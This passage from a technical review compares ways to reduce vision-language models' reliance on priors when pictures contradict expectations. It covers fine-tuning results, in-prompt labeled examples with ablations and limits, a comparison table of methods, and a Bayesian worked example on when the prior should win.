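| Accuracy on ordinary pictures, CDH-Bench | 94.2 | 94.0 |
| Accuracy on ordinary pictures, VLind-Bench | 91.6 | 91.9 |
| MMBench (English), a general test | 89.2 | 89.0 |

The results on ordinary pictures are the most important control. A model that had only learned to avoid the usual answer would have lost accuracy there, as many methods did on in-domain questions after training on VQA-CP. It is less clear how far the gains extend. Ling and colleagues removed the benchmarks' objects from the training data but took their 28 categories of unusual facts from the same three benchmarks, so they trained TACT on the kinds of unusual facts they tested it on.

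### Examples in the prompt

A user who cannot change a model's weights can still include solved examples in the prompt. Wang and colleagues tested this on counting legs, naming an animal's color, naming a traffic sign's shape, and judging an object's direction or position. Each prompt contained up to 32 pictures with questions and correct answers, followed by a new picture. The answers were balanced, and where possible half of the pictures fit expectations and half contradicted them.

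With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL's accuracy on pictures that contradict expectations rose by 27.2 points in the 235-billion-parameter version and by 15.1 in the 32-billion version. On ordinary pictures, the larger version gained 2.9 points and the smaller one lost 1.6. Models of about 30 billion parameters from five families gained 9.7 to 30.3 points on both kinds of picture combined.

The examples could have worked merely by revealing that odd answers are common. To test for such effects, the researchers varied them for the 32-billion model's counting questions:

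| Examples in the prompt | Counting accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 32.1 |
| 16 animals with correct leg counts | 54.4 |
| 16 pictures of shapes with correct counts | 43.5 |
| 16 blank pictures with the same answers | 28.4 |

Examples with blank pictures gave no benefit, so the answers alone were not enough. Examples of counting shapes helped even though they gave no information about animals. Both results suggest that the examples led the model to count what was in the picture. Even when a sentence stating the prior, such as "Dogs typically have 4 legs", preceded the question, 16 examples raised accuracy from 28.9% to 51.0%.

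An experiment on the model's internal processing helps explain why. The researchers blocked the image tokens that represented the animal's identity, such as "peacock", and gave the model no examples. Counting accuracy rose from 32.1% to 46.3%, whereas blocking the same number of random tokens lowered it to 28.2%. Part of the prior evidently comes from recognizing the animal, as Alzahrani and colleagues also found.

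The method has clear limits:

- Small models gain little and can get worse. Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters fell from 64.2% to 22.3% on direction questions.
- Counting legs on ordinary animals became 6 to 7 points less accurate in the two largest Qwen3-VL models.
- Examples did not reliably improve counts of 8 to 16 plain shapes, for which there is no prior to overcome. They seem to redirect an ability that the model already has.
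- In the direction task, every altered picture showed an object facing up or down, and no ordinary one did. Some of that task's gain, the largest for the 235-billion model at 39.8 points, may come from learning to use those two answers.

*Vision Language Models are Biased* reported little benefit from examples. Wang and colleagues attribute this result to the use of too few examples, whose answers varied too little.

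Another option is to show the model an ordinary version of the picture for comparison. *Seeing What Is Actually There* found that this often helps with counts and layouts, but models in several domains still frequently gave the expected answer. Some of the drop in biased answers may come from the models being less certain rather than using the picture better.

### Choosing a method

What a user can change about the model narrows the choice considerably:

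| Method | Access needed | Data needed | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF-VQA | Weights, to train with added branches | The original training set | A question-only and an image-only branch |
| Contrastive decoding | Logits for every token | None | A second run |
| Counterfactual examples | Weights | Altered examples with reliable answers | None |
| TACT | Weights | About 7,800 text examples | Longer answers, if the model reasons first |
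| Examples in the prompt | Prompt only | About 16 labeled pictures per task | A much longer prompt, sometimes over 100,000 tokens |
| "Describe it first" | Prompt only | None | A few more words |

For a large model available only through its prompt, labeled examples have the strongest evidence behind them, provided that the task is narrow enough for 16 pictures to represent it. TACT and training with the LPB score both require access to the weights, and TACT has the advantage of having been checked on ordinary pictures. Contrastive decoding needs neither labels nor training, but the evidence for it is weaker.

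None of these methods is appropriate for every photograph, because a blurred one may be less reliable than the prior. Suppose that 90% of the bananas a system encounters are yellow and the rest green, and that a photograph appears to show green ones. If the model reads colors correctly 95% of the time, the bananas are green with probability

(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.68

If blur reduces the reliability of the model's reading to 70%, the probability that the banana is green falls to 0.21, and "yellow" is the better answer. In this two-color case, the model should follow the picture only if its reading is right more than 90% of the time, which is the share of yellow bananas. A test set in which half the bananas are green would hide the errors caused by ignoring the prior, because any reading that is right more than half the time would then be more accurate than the prior.

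The right behavior also depends on whether the system should guess. When the bananas are hidden, "yellow" is the best guess, but CSS trains the model to give that answer a low score. This suits a system that should report when the image doesn't show the answer, but not one that must always answer. A developer can find where a correction stops helping by testing the model with and without it on photographs from actual use, grouped by clarity.
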